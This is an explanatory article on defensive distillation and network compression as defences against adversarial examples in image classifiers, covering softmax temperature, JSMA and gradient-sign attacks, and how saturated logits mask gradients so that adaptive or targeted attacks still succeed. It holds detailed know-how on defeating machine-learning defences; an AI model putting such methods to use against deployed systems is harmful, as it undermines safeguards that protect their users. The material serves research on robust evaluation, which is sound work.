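# Defensive distillation and network compression as defences against adversarial examples, and why they fail against attacks built for them

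## Adversarial examples, attackers and the softmax

Defensive distillation is a method of training an image classifier so that small, deliberate changes to a picture are less likely to fool it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), and Carlini and Wagner presented attacks that defeated it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Other researchers tried related defences that penalised a network for responding strongly to its input, removed weights or stored them at lower precision, or made the network random. Most of these defences did well against the attacks that existed when they appeared and much worse against attacks written for them. The difference comes largely from how a classifier converts scores into probabilities and how an attacker uses the slope of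 that conversion.

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image represented as a list of pixel intensities, and returns a class. An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the classifier labels differently from x, even though the change δ is too small to alter the label a person would give. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered a set of photographs almost imperceptibly, and AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

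Adversarial changes can reduce a network's accuracy far more than random noise does, even when they are much smaller. MNIST is a standard set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Szegedy and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy on MNIST to zero with changes whose standard deviation was about 0.06, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the accuracy was still 51%.

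### Measuring the size of a change

Whether δ counts as small depends on the measure. For a grey image of three pixels by three, δ is a list of nine changes. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. L2 is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δ₉²). L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel.

| Image | Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | one pixel by 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
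| 3 × 3 | every pixel by 0.1 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 28 × 28 | one pixel by 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 28 × 28 | every pixel by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Altering a single pixel is always a smaller change than faintly altering every pixel under L0, and always a larger one under L∞. Under L2, the answer depends on the size of the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, favoured L∞ because digital images typically keep 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to changes below that precision. Carlini and Wagner do not choose a best measure, and note that none matches human perception perfectly. The choice still matters when interpreting results, because a network that resists changes to a few pixels may be fooled by a faint change to all of them.

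### Logits, softmax, loss and gradient

A classifying network first computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, z. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. For three classes with logits 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At T = 20 the same logits give 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301, and as T grows without limit every probability approaches one third. Raising the temperature of a trained network shrinks the top class's lead but never changes which class is on top, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps their order.

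Training needs a number for how wrong the probabilities are. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss,

J = −Σᵢ yᵢ log qᵢ

where y is the label, written as a list of target probabilities. An ordinary "hard" label has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so the loss is just minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. With the three probabilities at T = 1, the loss is 0.14 if the first class is correct and 4.14 if the third is. A label can also be soft. Against the target (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) the loss is 0.94, and training would push the network to lower its first probability and raise the other two.

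Training reduces the loss by following its gradient, the list of slopes that gives the effect on the loss of a slight move in each weight. An attacker can run the same calculation with the weights fixed and the pixels free to move. At T = 1 the slope for pixel j is

∂J/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ) · ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ

Suppose that brightening one pixel lowers the first logit at a rate of 3, raises the second at a rate of 2 and does not change the third. If the first class is correct, the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel is (0.867 − 1) × (−3) + 0.117 × 2, or about 0.63, so brightening the pixel by 0.01 adds only about 0.006 to the loss. But an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and the gradient gives the direction that increases the loss for all of them at once.

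Slopes can be much steeper than this. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, trained a toy network with two inputs to compute logical AND. With the first input at 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 moved the output from 0.11 to 0.95.

When the network is almost certain of the right answer, the factor qᵢ − yᵢ in the formula is nearly zero for every class, so the attacker's gradient nearly vanishes. Researchers call it gradient masking when a defence makes gradients useless in this or a similar way without removing the adversarial examples.

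### What the attacker wants and knows

A claim that a network is robust means little without a description of the attacker, which security researchers call a threat model. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For adversarial examples, the main capability is a budget, which limits the size of δ under one of the distance measures.

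An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong class t that the attacker chose beforehand. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign may not care what the software mistakes it for, but a forger who alters the digits on a cheque needs the machine to read a larger amount. Targeted attacks are harder, and anyone who can carry them out for every class can also carry out an untargeted attack by trying each wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

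The word "targeted" is also used more loosely for an attack designed around a particular defence or network. The technical term is an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who exploits knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker is allowed to adapt again.

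An attack can be targeted without being adaptive, and the reverse. An off-the-shelf method that turns a 3 into an 8, run unchanged against a defended network, is targeted but not adaptive. If its author rewrites it to get round the defence and accepts any wrong digit, it becomes adaptive but untargeted. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats adaptivity as the property that matters for testing a defence. It states that resisting non-adaptive attacks is necessary but not sufficient, and that an evaluation that stops there is "of very limited utility". *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) makes the same demand for adaptive testing, ten years after defensive distillation.

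Papernot and colleagues ranked attackers by how much they know about the model in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The strongest have the training data, the architecture and every weight. Weaker attackers can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, and the weakest can only collect input–output pairs that they did not choose. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients. Carlini and Wagner assume this level of access and call the assumption conservative and realistic, because an attacker without it can often train a substitute network and attack that instead.

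In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on one network and uses them against another. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second half, then made adversarial examples for the first network only. These fooled the second network 26.2% of the time and the third 5.9%. When the researchers enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the figures rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size produced error rates below 3%. An attacker who accepts a somewhat larger δ can therefore make a network misclassify many images without computing its gradients.

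### The standard attacks around 2015

Three attacks were in common use when defensive distillation appeared. All three use the network's gradients, and each keeps the adversarial example close to the original input under a different measure of distance.

The attack of Szegedy and colleagues is named after L-BFGS, a general-purpose numerical optimiser. The attacker picks a wrong class t and minimises c·‖δ‖ + J(x + δ, t), keeping every pixel between 0 and 1, and repeats the search with different values of the constant c to find the closest adversarial example. The adversarial examples are close to the original images in L2 distance (the average distortion over 64 AlexNet images was 0.0065), but repeating the optimisation takes a lot of computation.

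Goodfellow and colleagues offered a cheap alternative, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and shifts every pixel by the same amount ε. The untargeted form climbs the loss for the correct label y, and the targeted form descends the loss for the chosen class t:

untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

This attack changes each pixel by at most ε, so it is an L∞ attack. It is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest possible change. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the untargeted form made a well-performing network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels.

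Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear, and cited the success of this one crude step as evidence. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. If a score is roughly a weighted sum of n pixels, and the weights have average size m, then shifting every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score adds up to a change of εmn. With 784 pixels, ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05, the score rises by 3.9, nearly twice the lead that the top logit had in the three-class example.

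The Jacobian saliency map attack, or JSMA, is a targeted attack that keeps L0 small. Papernot and colleagues compute the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every class output with respect to every pixel, and use it to score pairs of pixels by how strongly they raise the target class and lower all the others. They use pairs because few single pixels do both, and one pixel can compensate for a minor flaw in the other. The attack changes the best pair, recomputes the table and repeats until the network outputs the target class or the budget runs out. On MNIST, it reached the target class 97.10% of the time and altered an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 of 784.

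### Distillation and compression before they were defences

Distillation began as a way to reduce the computation needed to run accurate models. Averaging the predictions of many networks usually improves accuracy, as does training one very large network, but either may require too much computation to serve many users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators by training a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one.

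Hinton and colleagues trained the small network on the large network's outputs, and not just the correct labels, because the probabilities of the wrong classes also contain information. A good classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot. One handwritten 2 may get a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while another 2 may get the reverse. At T = 1, probabilities this small have almost no influence on the cross-entropy loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore ran the large network at a high temperature, which evened out its probabilities, and used these as soft labels to train the small network at the same temperature. After training, they set the small network's temperature back to 1.

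During this training, the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit zᵢ of the small network is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, where p is the soft label. When T is large compared with the logits, and each network's logits average zero, this is approximately (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²), where v is the large network's logits and N is the number of classes. So at high temperature the small network learns to copy the large one's logits.

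On MNIST, the large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training, but only 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels at T = 20. The researchers then left every 3 out of the small network's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although it had learned what a 3 looks like only from the soft labels on images of other digits. Defensive distillation uses the same procedure but gives the second network the same architecture as the first, because the aim is to resist adversarial examples rather than to make the network smaller.

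Compression, which shrinks an existing network instead of training a new one, also had a practical purpose. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) wanted to run large networks on phones, where fetching weights from memory drains the battery. On the hardware they considered, reading one 32-bit number from main memory took 640 picojoules, while adding two such numbers took 0.9. A network with a billion connections, running 20 times a second, would use 12.8 watts for memory access alone.

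Their remedy was pruning. They trained a network normally, deleted every connection whose weight fell below a threshold, and retrained the remaining weights to compensate. This reduced AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. Without retraining, accuracy began to drop when a third of the connections remained, rather than about a tenth.

*Deep Compression* (Han, Mao and Dally, 2015) added quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The paper's method sorts each layer's weights into clusters and replaces each weight with a value shared by its cluster. A layer with 16 weights of 32 bits each takes up 512 bits. With four shared values, it needs 128 bits for the values and 2 bits per weight to record which one applies, for a total of 160 bits. Pruning, quantisation and a final step of lossless compression shrank AlexNet from 240 megabytes to 6.9 without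 raising its error rate on the ImageNet photographs.

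## How defensive distillation trains a network, and the first results

Papernot and colleagues presented defensive distillation at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy on 24 May 2016, when few effective defences existed. They wanted a defence that left the network's architecture almost unchanged and preserved its accuracy and speed. It also had to work on inputs fairly close to the training data, since people can easily spot inputs that are far from it. Distillation suited these aims because it changes only the training, so the finished network runs as fast as the original. The defender trains twice instead of once and never has to generate an adversarial example.

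### The procedure

The defender chooses a temperature T well above 1 and then takes four steps:

1. Train a network F on the images and their hard labels, dividing the logits by T in the softmax throughout.
2. Run F on every training image, still at temperature T, and record its output probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network Fᵈ, with the same architecture as F, on the same images and the soft labels, again at temperature T.
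4. Discard F, set the temperature of Fᵈ to 1, and use Fᵈ to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues give the example of a badly written 7 that looks like a 1. Its hard label is just 7. F might assign a probability of 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1, and Fᵈ then learns from both probabilities.

At high temperatures the soft labels are much flatter than this. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and ships. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, the highest of the ten class probabilities averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40. A uniform output would give each class a probability of 0.10.

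Researchers are still varying this method a decade later. In *E-SMAD*, Naseem, Hu and colleagues (2026) train several second networks from one first network and average their logits. They always give the correct class the lowest temperature and randomly assign the higher temperatures to the wrong classes, with a different assignment for each second network.

Papernot and colleagues gave three arguments that the procedure should make a network more robust. They described their analysis as a first step for others to build on rather than a definitive case.

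### First argument: soft labels constrain every output

With a hard label, the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class. Papernot and colleagues argued that training then drives all the other outputs towards 0, which makes the network overconfident and leaves most of its weights unconstrained. With a soft label, every output has its own nonzero target. The soft label for an 8, for example, can give some probability to 3, because the two digits share shapes. Papernot and colleagues expected a network trained on soft labels to fit the training images less tightly and to give more sensible outputs for images close to them.

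Defensive distillation is meant to reduce overfitting. Carlini and Wagner explain that this might remove adversarial examples if they lie in "blind spots" that a highly non-linear network acquires by overfitting. But if Goodfellow and colleagues are right that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, there is little reason to expect soft labels to help.

The argument also overstates the difference between the two kinds of label. Hinton and colleagues give the slope of the loss with respect to logit i as (qᵢ − yᵢ)/T. For a wrong class under a hard label, yᵢ is 0 and the slope is qᵢ/T, so training pushes that logit down as long as the class has any probability. Hard labels therefore also constrain every output, and soft labels only change each output's target value.

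There is a further difficulty in what the second network learns. For each training image, its loss is

H(F(x)) + KL(F(x) ‖ Fᵈ(x))

The first term is the entropy of the soft label, which measures how spread out its probabilities are. Training Fᵈ cannot change this term. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when Fᵈ gives exactly the same probabilities as F. Fᵈ can copy F perfectly because the two networks have the same architecture.

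Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that Fᵈ should in theory converge to F. They argued that Fᵈ behaves better because real training only approximates the best solution and uses a finite number of images. If so, the benefit of the second round of training depends on Fᵈ failing to match its targets, and their argument does not explain why that failure should make a network more robust.

A later experiment separates the effect of temperature from that of soft labels. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained single networks on hard labels at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and ran them at T = 1. They attacked these networks with untargeted projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps while keeping the total change to each colour value within a limit, here 8/255.

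A ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, classified none of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly when trained at temperature T = 1, and 0.56% of them at T = 10. Its accuracy on attacked images rose to 91.09% at T = 30 and 94.29% at T = 100, almost the same as its 95.05% accuracy on unaltered images. A high training temperature can therefore make a network appear much more robust without distillation.

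The gain depends heavily on the attack. Against a method of Carlini and Wagner's with the same budget, the network trained at T = 100 got only 37.32% right, compared with 19.19% for the one trained at T = 1. Xuan and colleagues also state that networks trained at high temperatures do not resist targeted attacks. They explain that all the wrong classes are about equally far away in such a network, so the gradient gives an untargeted attack no clear direction, while a targeted attack has one from the start. This also matters for newer variants, since Naseem and colleagues' threat model covers only untargeted attacks.

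### Second argument: the Jacobian shrinks as the temperature rises

The Jacobian is the table of slopes that JSMA uses to choose pixels. Papernot and colleagues derived its entries for a network at temperature T. In terms of the probabilities q and logits z, their result is

∂qᵢ/∂xⱼ = (qᵢ/T) · Σₗ qₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

They concluded that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature T shrinks every entry, both because of the factor 1/T and because the softmax divides the logits by T before exponentiating them. An attacker would then need to change the input more to change the output.

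In the three-class example from the previous section, the logits are 4, 2 and 0, and brightening a certain pixel lowers the first at a rate of 3, raises the second at a rate of 2 and leaves the third unchanged. The probability of the first class then falls at a rate of 0.55 at T = 1 but only 0.047 at T = 20, about a twelfth as fast.

A higher temperature reliably flattens the slopes only when the logits are not already large compared with the temperature. If the logits are 40, 20 and 0, with the same rates of change as before, the probability of the first class at T = 1 is so close to 1 that it falls at a rate of only about 10⁻⁸. Raising the temperature to 20 moves that probability further from 1 and increases the rate to about 0.05.

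A bigger gap in the argument is that the network is attacked at temperature 1, not T. The last step of the procedure resets the temperature, and for the logits 4, 2 and 0 this would make the slope twelve times steeper again. Papernot and colleagues offered only an intuition for why the benefit should survive, and said that this needed further formal analysis. Changing the temperature does not change the weights or the order of the classes, so they supposed that the weights still encode the low sensitivity learned during training.

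The slopes depend on the logits' sizes as well as their order, and training at a high temperature changes those sizes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the logits grow roughly in proportion to T, so the distilled network at T = 1 resembles the example with logits of 40, 20 and 0.

### Third argument: a stable learning rule generalises

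The last argument comes from learning theory, where a learning rule is a procedure that turns a training set into a classifier. A rule is stable if replacing one of the n training examples changes the classifier's loss on any example by at most ε(n), which goes to zero as n grows. It is an asymptotic empirical risk minimiser if its average loss on the training set approaches the lowest that any classifier of the same family can achieve. Shalev-Shwartz and collaborators had proved that a rule with both properties generalises, meaning its expected loss on new examples from the same source approaches the best possible for that family.

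Papernot and colleagues applied this theorem to the soft labels. They argued that if two training sets differ in one image, the first networks trained on them will, at a suitable temperature, give nearly the same probabilities to every image, so the relabelled training sets will be nearly the same. They took this to satisfy the stability condition. Since training also minimises the empirical risk, they concluded that the distilled network generalises well.

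But the theorem requires the final classifiers to have similar losses, and similar labels do not guarantee that. Training a deep network is a non-convex problem, so two runs on almost identical data can reach different solutions. High temperatures also make the labels similar whatever the training images were, because all the probabilities approach 1/N, where N is the number of classes. Papernot and colleagues conceded that they had not strictly proved that distillation improves generalisation, and the slides from their conference talk list only the first two arguments.

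Even a complete proof of better generalisation would not have shown that the network resists attack, because generalisation concerns the average loss on new images from the same source, while an attacker searches for the worst image near a given one. The undefended MNIST network in the experiments below generalised very well, classifying 99.51% of the test images correctly, but the attack still succeeded in 95.89% of attempts.

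### The attack experiments

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence on two networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Each had nine layers by their count: four convolutional layers, two pooling layers, two fully connected layers and the softmax. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters across the whole image, and pooling layers shrink the result. The CIFAR-10 network was wider. They trained both networks for 50 passes through the data. Without distillation, accuracy was 99.51% on MNIST and 80.95% on CIFAR-10.

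The experiments used JSMA to attack 100 randomly chosen test images from each dataset. Each image was attacked once for each of the nine wrong classes, which makes 900 targeted attempts per network. JSMA set each feature it selected to a fixed high value, and an attempt failed if it had not reached the target class after changing 112 features.

That limit came from an experiment on human perception in the paper that introduced JSMA. Papernot and colleagues showed 184 people a total of 1,707 digits with varying numbers of altered pixels. People correctly classified 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels altered (112 of 784), and only 71% of digits with more altered pixels than that. The researchers used the same limit of 112 for CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 colour values, so the attacker could change only 3.6% of the features.

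The results depended strongly on the training temperature:

| Training temperature | Attack success, CIFAR-10 (%) | Attack success, MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89 | 95.89 |
| 1 | 92.78 | 91 |
| 2 | 87.67 | 82.23 |
| 5 | 67 | 24.67 |
| 10 | 47.56 | 6.78 |
| 20 | 18.23 | 1.34 |
| 30 | 13.23 | 1.44 |
| 40 | 9.34 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 6.23 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 5.11 | 0.45 |

At T = 100, about 4 of the 900 attempts on MNIST succeeded, and 46 of the 900 on CIFAR-10. Above T = 20, the MNIST results vary by nine attempts at most, which probably means nothing. The CIFAR-10 figures are slightly uncertain because the paper's text gives a fall in the success rate from 89.9% to 16.76% at T = 20, while its table gives 87.89% to 18.23%. The difference is too small to affect the overall pattern.

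The row for T = 1 is further evidence against the first argument. Distillation at T = 1 still trains the second network on the first one's probabilities, and on CIFAR-10 those were probably far from hard labels, since their maximum averaged 0.72. Yet the attack succeeded slightly more often than without distillation.

Papernot and colleagues found that the curve flattens at about T = 40 on CIFAR-10. They suggested that by then the soft labels are so close to uniform that raising the temperature further makes little difference. The defence therefore looked best when the soft labels showed the least visible difference between classes. Those small differences could still carry information, as they did for Hinton and colleagues, but the pattern also fits an explanation based on temperature alone.

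Distillation had little effect on accuracy. At T = 20, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. Across all temperatures, any drop was less than 1.28% on MNIST and at most 1.37% on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the MNIST network and distilled it at T = 100, its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.1%.

Papernot and colleagues designed JSMA to compute slopes from the logits rather than the softmax probabilities, because the softmax produced extreme slopes and made the choice of pixels less reliable. But they told Carlini and Wagner in private correspondence that they had used the softmax probabilities when attacking the distilled networks. The tests therefore used a version of the attack that Papernot and colleagues had found to work less well on ordinary networks.

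### Gradients, robustness and confidence

Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Without distillation, 4,763 images had a mean gradient size above 0.001. After distillation at T = 100, only 172 did. The number of images with a mean below 10⁻⁴⁰ rose from 8 to 7,908. These measurements are the source of the widely quoted claim that distillation reduces the gradients by a factor of more than 10³⁰. The researchers interpreted the reduction as evidence that the network had become smoother, so fooling it would require larger changes.

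Gradients this small are hard to interpret. The researchers used 32-bit floating-point numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and round anything much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. Many of the 7,908 gradients may therefore have been zero only because of rounding. If so, the factor of 10³⁰ partly reflects the limits of the number format. Either way, it does not measure how much an image must change before the network classifies it differently.

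To estimate that distance, Papernot and colleagues defined the robustness of a network as the smallest change that makes it misclassify an image, averaged over images:

ρ(F) = E[ min { ‖δ‖ : F(x + δ) ≠ F(x) } ]

Here F(x) is the class the network chooses. Nobody can check every possible δ, so they ran JSMA against all nine wrong classes for each of the 10,000 test images and took the smallest number of changed features. On MNIST, this minimum rose from 1.55% of the features without distillation to 13.79% at T = 20, an increase of 790%. The highest value they reported was 14.08%. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at T = 50, an increase of 556%.

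The MNIST figures look less impressive in pixels. An average change of 1.55% is 12 pixels and 14.08% is 110, but the attack could change at most 112. The paper that introduced JSMA counted each failed attempt as the maximum allowed change when averaging over all attempts. If the same convention applied here, the average of 110 mainly reflects that the attack usually failed within the limit.

This is a general problem with measuring robustness by attack. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack can only give an upper bound on robustness. If an attack succeeds by changing 12 pixels, the true minimum is 12 or fewer, but if it fails at 112, a better attack might still succeed with 12. The definition of ρ uses the smallest change that any attack could find, but the experiment measured the smallest that JSMA found.

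Finally, Papernot and colleagues measured confidence on CIFAR-10 by averaging the probability that the network gave to its answer, counting wrong answers as zero. The average rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. Since the network at T = 20 got 81.39% of the images right, its average confidence in its correct answers must have been about 99.6%.

This fits poorly with the first argument, that soft labels would prevent overconfident predictions. It also suggests another reason the gradients are tiny, since gradients nearly vanish whenever a network gives the right answer a probability close to 1.

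### What the first tests left out

JSMA was targeted but not adaptive, since its inventors designed it before the defence existed and did not adapt it to get round distillation. Papernot and colleagues also left other distance measures to future work. JSMA changes a few pixels by a large amount, so the experiments gave little evidence about attacks that change every pixel slightly.

Papernot and McDaniel (2016) addressed that second gap in a short follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. They attacked the same kind of MNIST network with the fast gradient sign method, allowing each pixel to change by 0.3. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of the 10,000 test images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% after distillation at T = 100. But this was also an existing attack that depended on the gradient of the network's loss, so its failure could not show whether distillation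 had removed the adversarial examples or only the gradients that these attacks needed.

In the same month, July 2016, Carlini and Wagner published their first attack on the defence. Papernot and McDaniel (2017) wrote in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that the original method had worked against the attacks known at the time but that attackers could now evade it, partly because of gradient masking. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the early figures. It reports that attack success fell from 95% to less than 0.5% and that gradients shrank by a factor of 10³⁰, and it attributes the fall in attack success to the smaller gradients.

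## What distillation does to gradients, and why targeted attacks get through

The near-zero gradients in the first experiments came mostly from the size of the distilled network's logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a large number pushes its softmax probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that their gradients almost vanish, but it doesn't make any image harder to attack. Training at a high temperature and then resetting the temperature to 1 has nearly the same effect.

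### Why the logits grow

At temperature T, the softmax divides the logits z by T, so the training loss depends only on z/T. Suppose an ordinary network fits an image with logits of 4, 2 and 0, where the first class is correct. At T = 100, those logits would give almost equal probabilities, and the loss would be 1.08 instead of 0.14. Training therefore pushes the logits apart. Logits of 400, 200 and 0 would restore the original probabilities, and the network can produce them by multiplying the weights and biases of its last layer by 100.

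The first network learns large logits from the hard labels. The second network is trained to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. This requires the same differences between logits, so its logits also become large.

Carlini and Wagner checked this on MNIST by measuring the L1 norm of the logits, which is the sum of their absolute values. The mean was 5.8 (standard deviation 6.4) without distillation and 482 (standard deviation 457) after distillation at T = 100, an increase of about 83 times. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found logits roughly 15 times larger at T = 30. Both factors are smaller than T, perhaps because the slope of the loss with respect to each logit contains a factor of 1/T, which slows the logits' growth.

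The last step resets the temperature to 1 but leaves the logits unchanged. With logits of 400, 200 and 0, the second class gets a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Carlini and Wagner describe the typical output of a ten-class network as 1 − 9ε for the chosen class and ε for each of the others, where ε is usually so small that a 32-bit number rounds it to zero. The softmax is saturated, meaning even a large change in the logits has almost no effect on its output.

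### Gradient masking

A saturated softmax gives little indication of how far an image is from being misclassified. Suppose the correct class's logit leads by 5, and moving the image in a certain direction reduces this lead by 50 per unit of distance. The network changes its answer after a distance of 0.1. If all the logits become 100 times larger, the lead is 500 and falls by 5,000 per unit, so the answer still changes after 0.1. But the slope of the correct class's probability at the starting point drops from 0.33 to less than 10⁻²¹³.

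These leads are realistic in scale, since one logit cannot exceed another by more than the L1 norm of the logits. But a distilled network's logits are not an exact multiple of an undistilled network's, because training can also move the boundaries between classes. The calculation shows only that tiny gradients are not evidence that training has moved those boundaries further from the images.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) introduced the term gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Its output is constant except where it jumps from one class to another, so an attacker can't use the gradient to find the jumps but can look for them in other ways. They argued that hiding the directions in which a model is sensitive is generally a flawed defence,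 because an attacker who discovers them by other means can carry out the same attack.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) lists several ways to mask gradients, including operations with no derivative, such as JPEG compression, and training that reshapes the loss in a small region around each data point. It puts defensive distillation in a separate category, where the gradient exists but vanishes numerically. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily causes masking, excluding those in which the network learns to mislead gradient descent.

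Papernot and McDaniel conceded in 2017 that distillation masks gradients, and also referred to the method's "numerical instabilities". Their revised version keeps the first network at T = 1 throughout and takes its information from the logits rather than from high-temperature probabilities.

### The gradient of each kind of attack

Whether the gradient vanishes depends on the label that the attacker puts into the loss. With a hard label for class c, the cross-entropy loss at T = 1 is

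J = −log q_c = −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

To find the slope for logit zᵢ, differentiate the two terms separately. The first gives −1 if i is the labelled class and 0 otherwise, which is −yᵢ. The second gives exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is qᵢ. Therefore

∂J/∂zᵢ = qᵢ − yᵢ

This is the factor from the first section's formula for a pixel's slope. It has the same form in any network that ends in a softmax and uses this loss.

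An untargeted attack climbs the loss for the correct label, and a targeted attack descends the loss for a wrong one. Take a network with two classes, in which the correct class's logit is ahead by g. The wrong class then has probability p = 1/(1 + eᵍ), and the slopes are:

| Attack | Slope for the correct class's logit | Slope for the wrong class's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | −p | p |
| Targeted | 1 − p | −(1 − p) |

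With a lead of 5, the untargeted slopes have size 0.0067 and the targeted slopes 0.993. With a lead of 500, the sizes are about 10⁻²¹⁷ and 1. The network is almost certain of the correct class, so its loss is nearly zero under the correct label and very large under the wrong one.

The difference in size should not matter to the fast gradient sign method, which uses only the sign of each pixel's slope. In a two-class network, both forms of the attack move every pixel by ε in the direction that reduces g, so they would produce the same image if the arithmetic were exact. If one succeeds and the other fails, the cause must be how the computer calculates the slopes.

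The targeted slope is large only because the loss contains a logarithm. The wrong class's probability p has a slope of p(1 − p) with respect to its own logit, which is also about 10⁻²¹⁷ when the lead is 500. Differentiating log p divides this slope by p, which leaves a value close to 1. Targeting therefore doesn't help an attack that follows the gradient of p. It can also fail to help an attack that uses log p if the program calculates p first and rounds it to zero, because the program then can't divide by p. Calculating the loss directly from the logits avoids this problem.

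This may explain an apparent contradiction. Carlini and Wagner reported that L-BFGS, a targeted attack, failed on distilled networks because the gradient of the softmax output was almost always zero. Later researchers used targeted attacks with the same cross-entropy loss and did not have this problem.

### Where rounding sets in

The 32-bit floating-point format can represent numbers very close to zero precisely, but not numbers very close to 1. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) explains how this affects standard software, which subtracts the largest logit from all the others before exponentiating. For a correctly classified image, the denominator of the softmax becomes 1 + e⁻ᵐ, where m is the margin (the same as the lead g when there are two classes). At a margin of about 16.6, e⁻ᵐ is so small that adding it to 1 has no effect. The software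 then gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, and both the loss and its slope with respect to that class's logit become zero.

The slopes for the wrong classes last longer, because the program does not calculate them by subtracting from 1. They keep their normal precision up to a margin of about 88. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so they disappear completely by a margin of about 103. For two classes, the untargeted attack is affected as follows:

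| Lead | Exact size of the untargeted slopes | Result in standard 32-bit code |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | both slopes survive |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | the correct class's slope is zero |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | the wrong class's slope has also lost most of its precision |
| 500 | 7.1 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | both slopes are zero |

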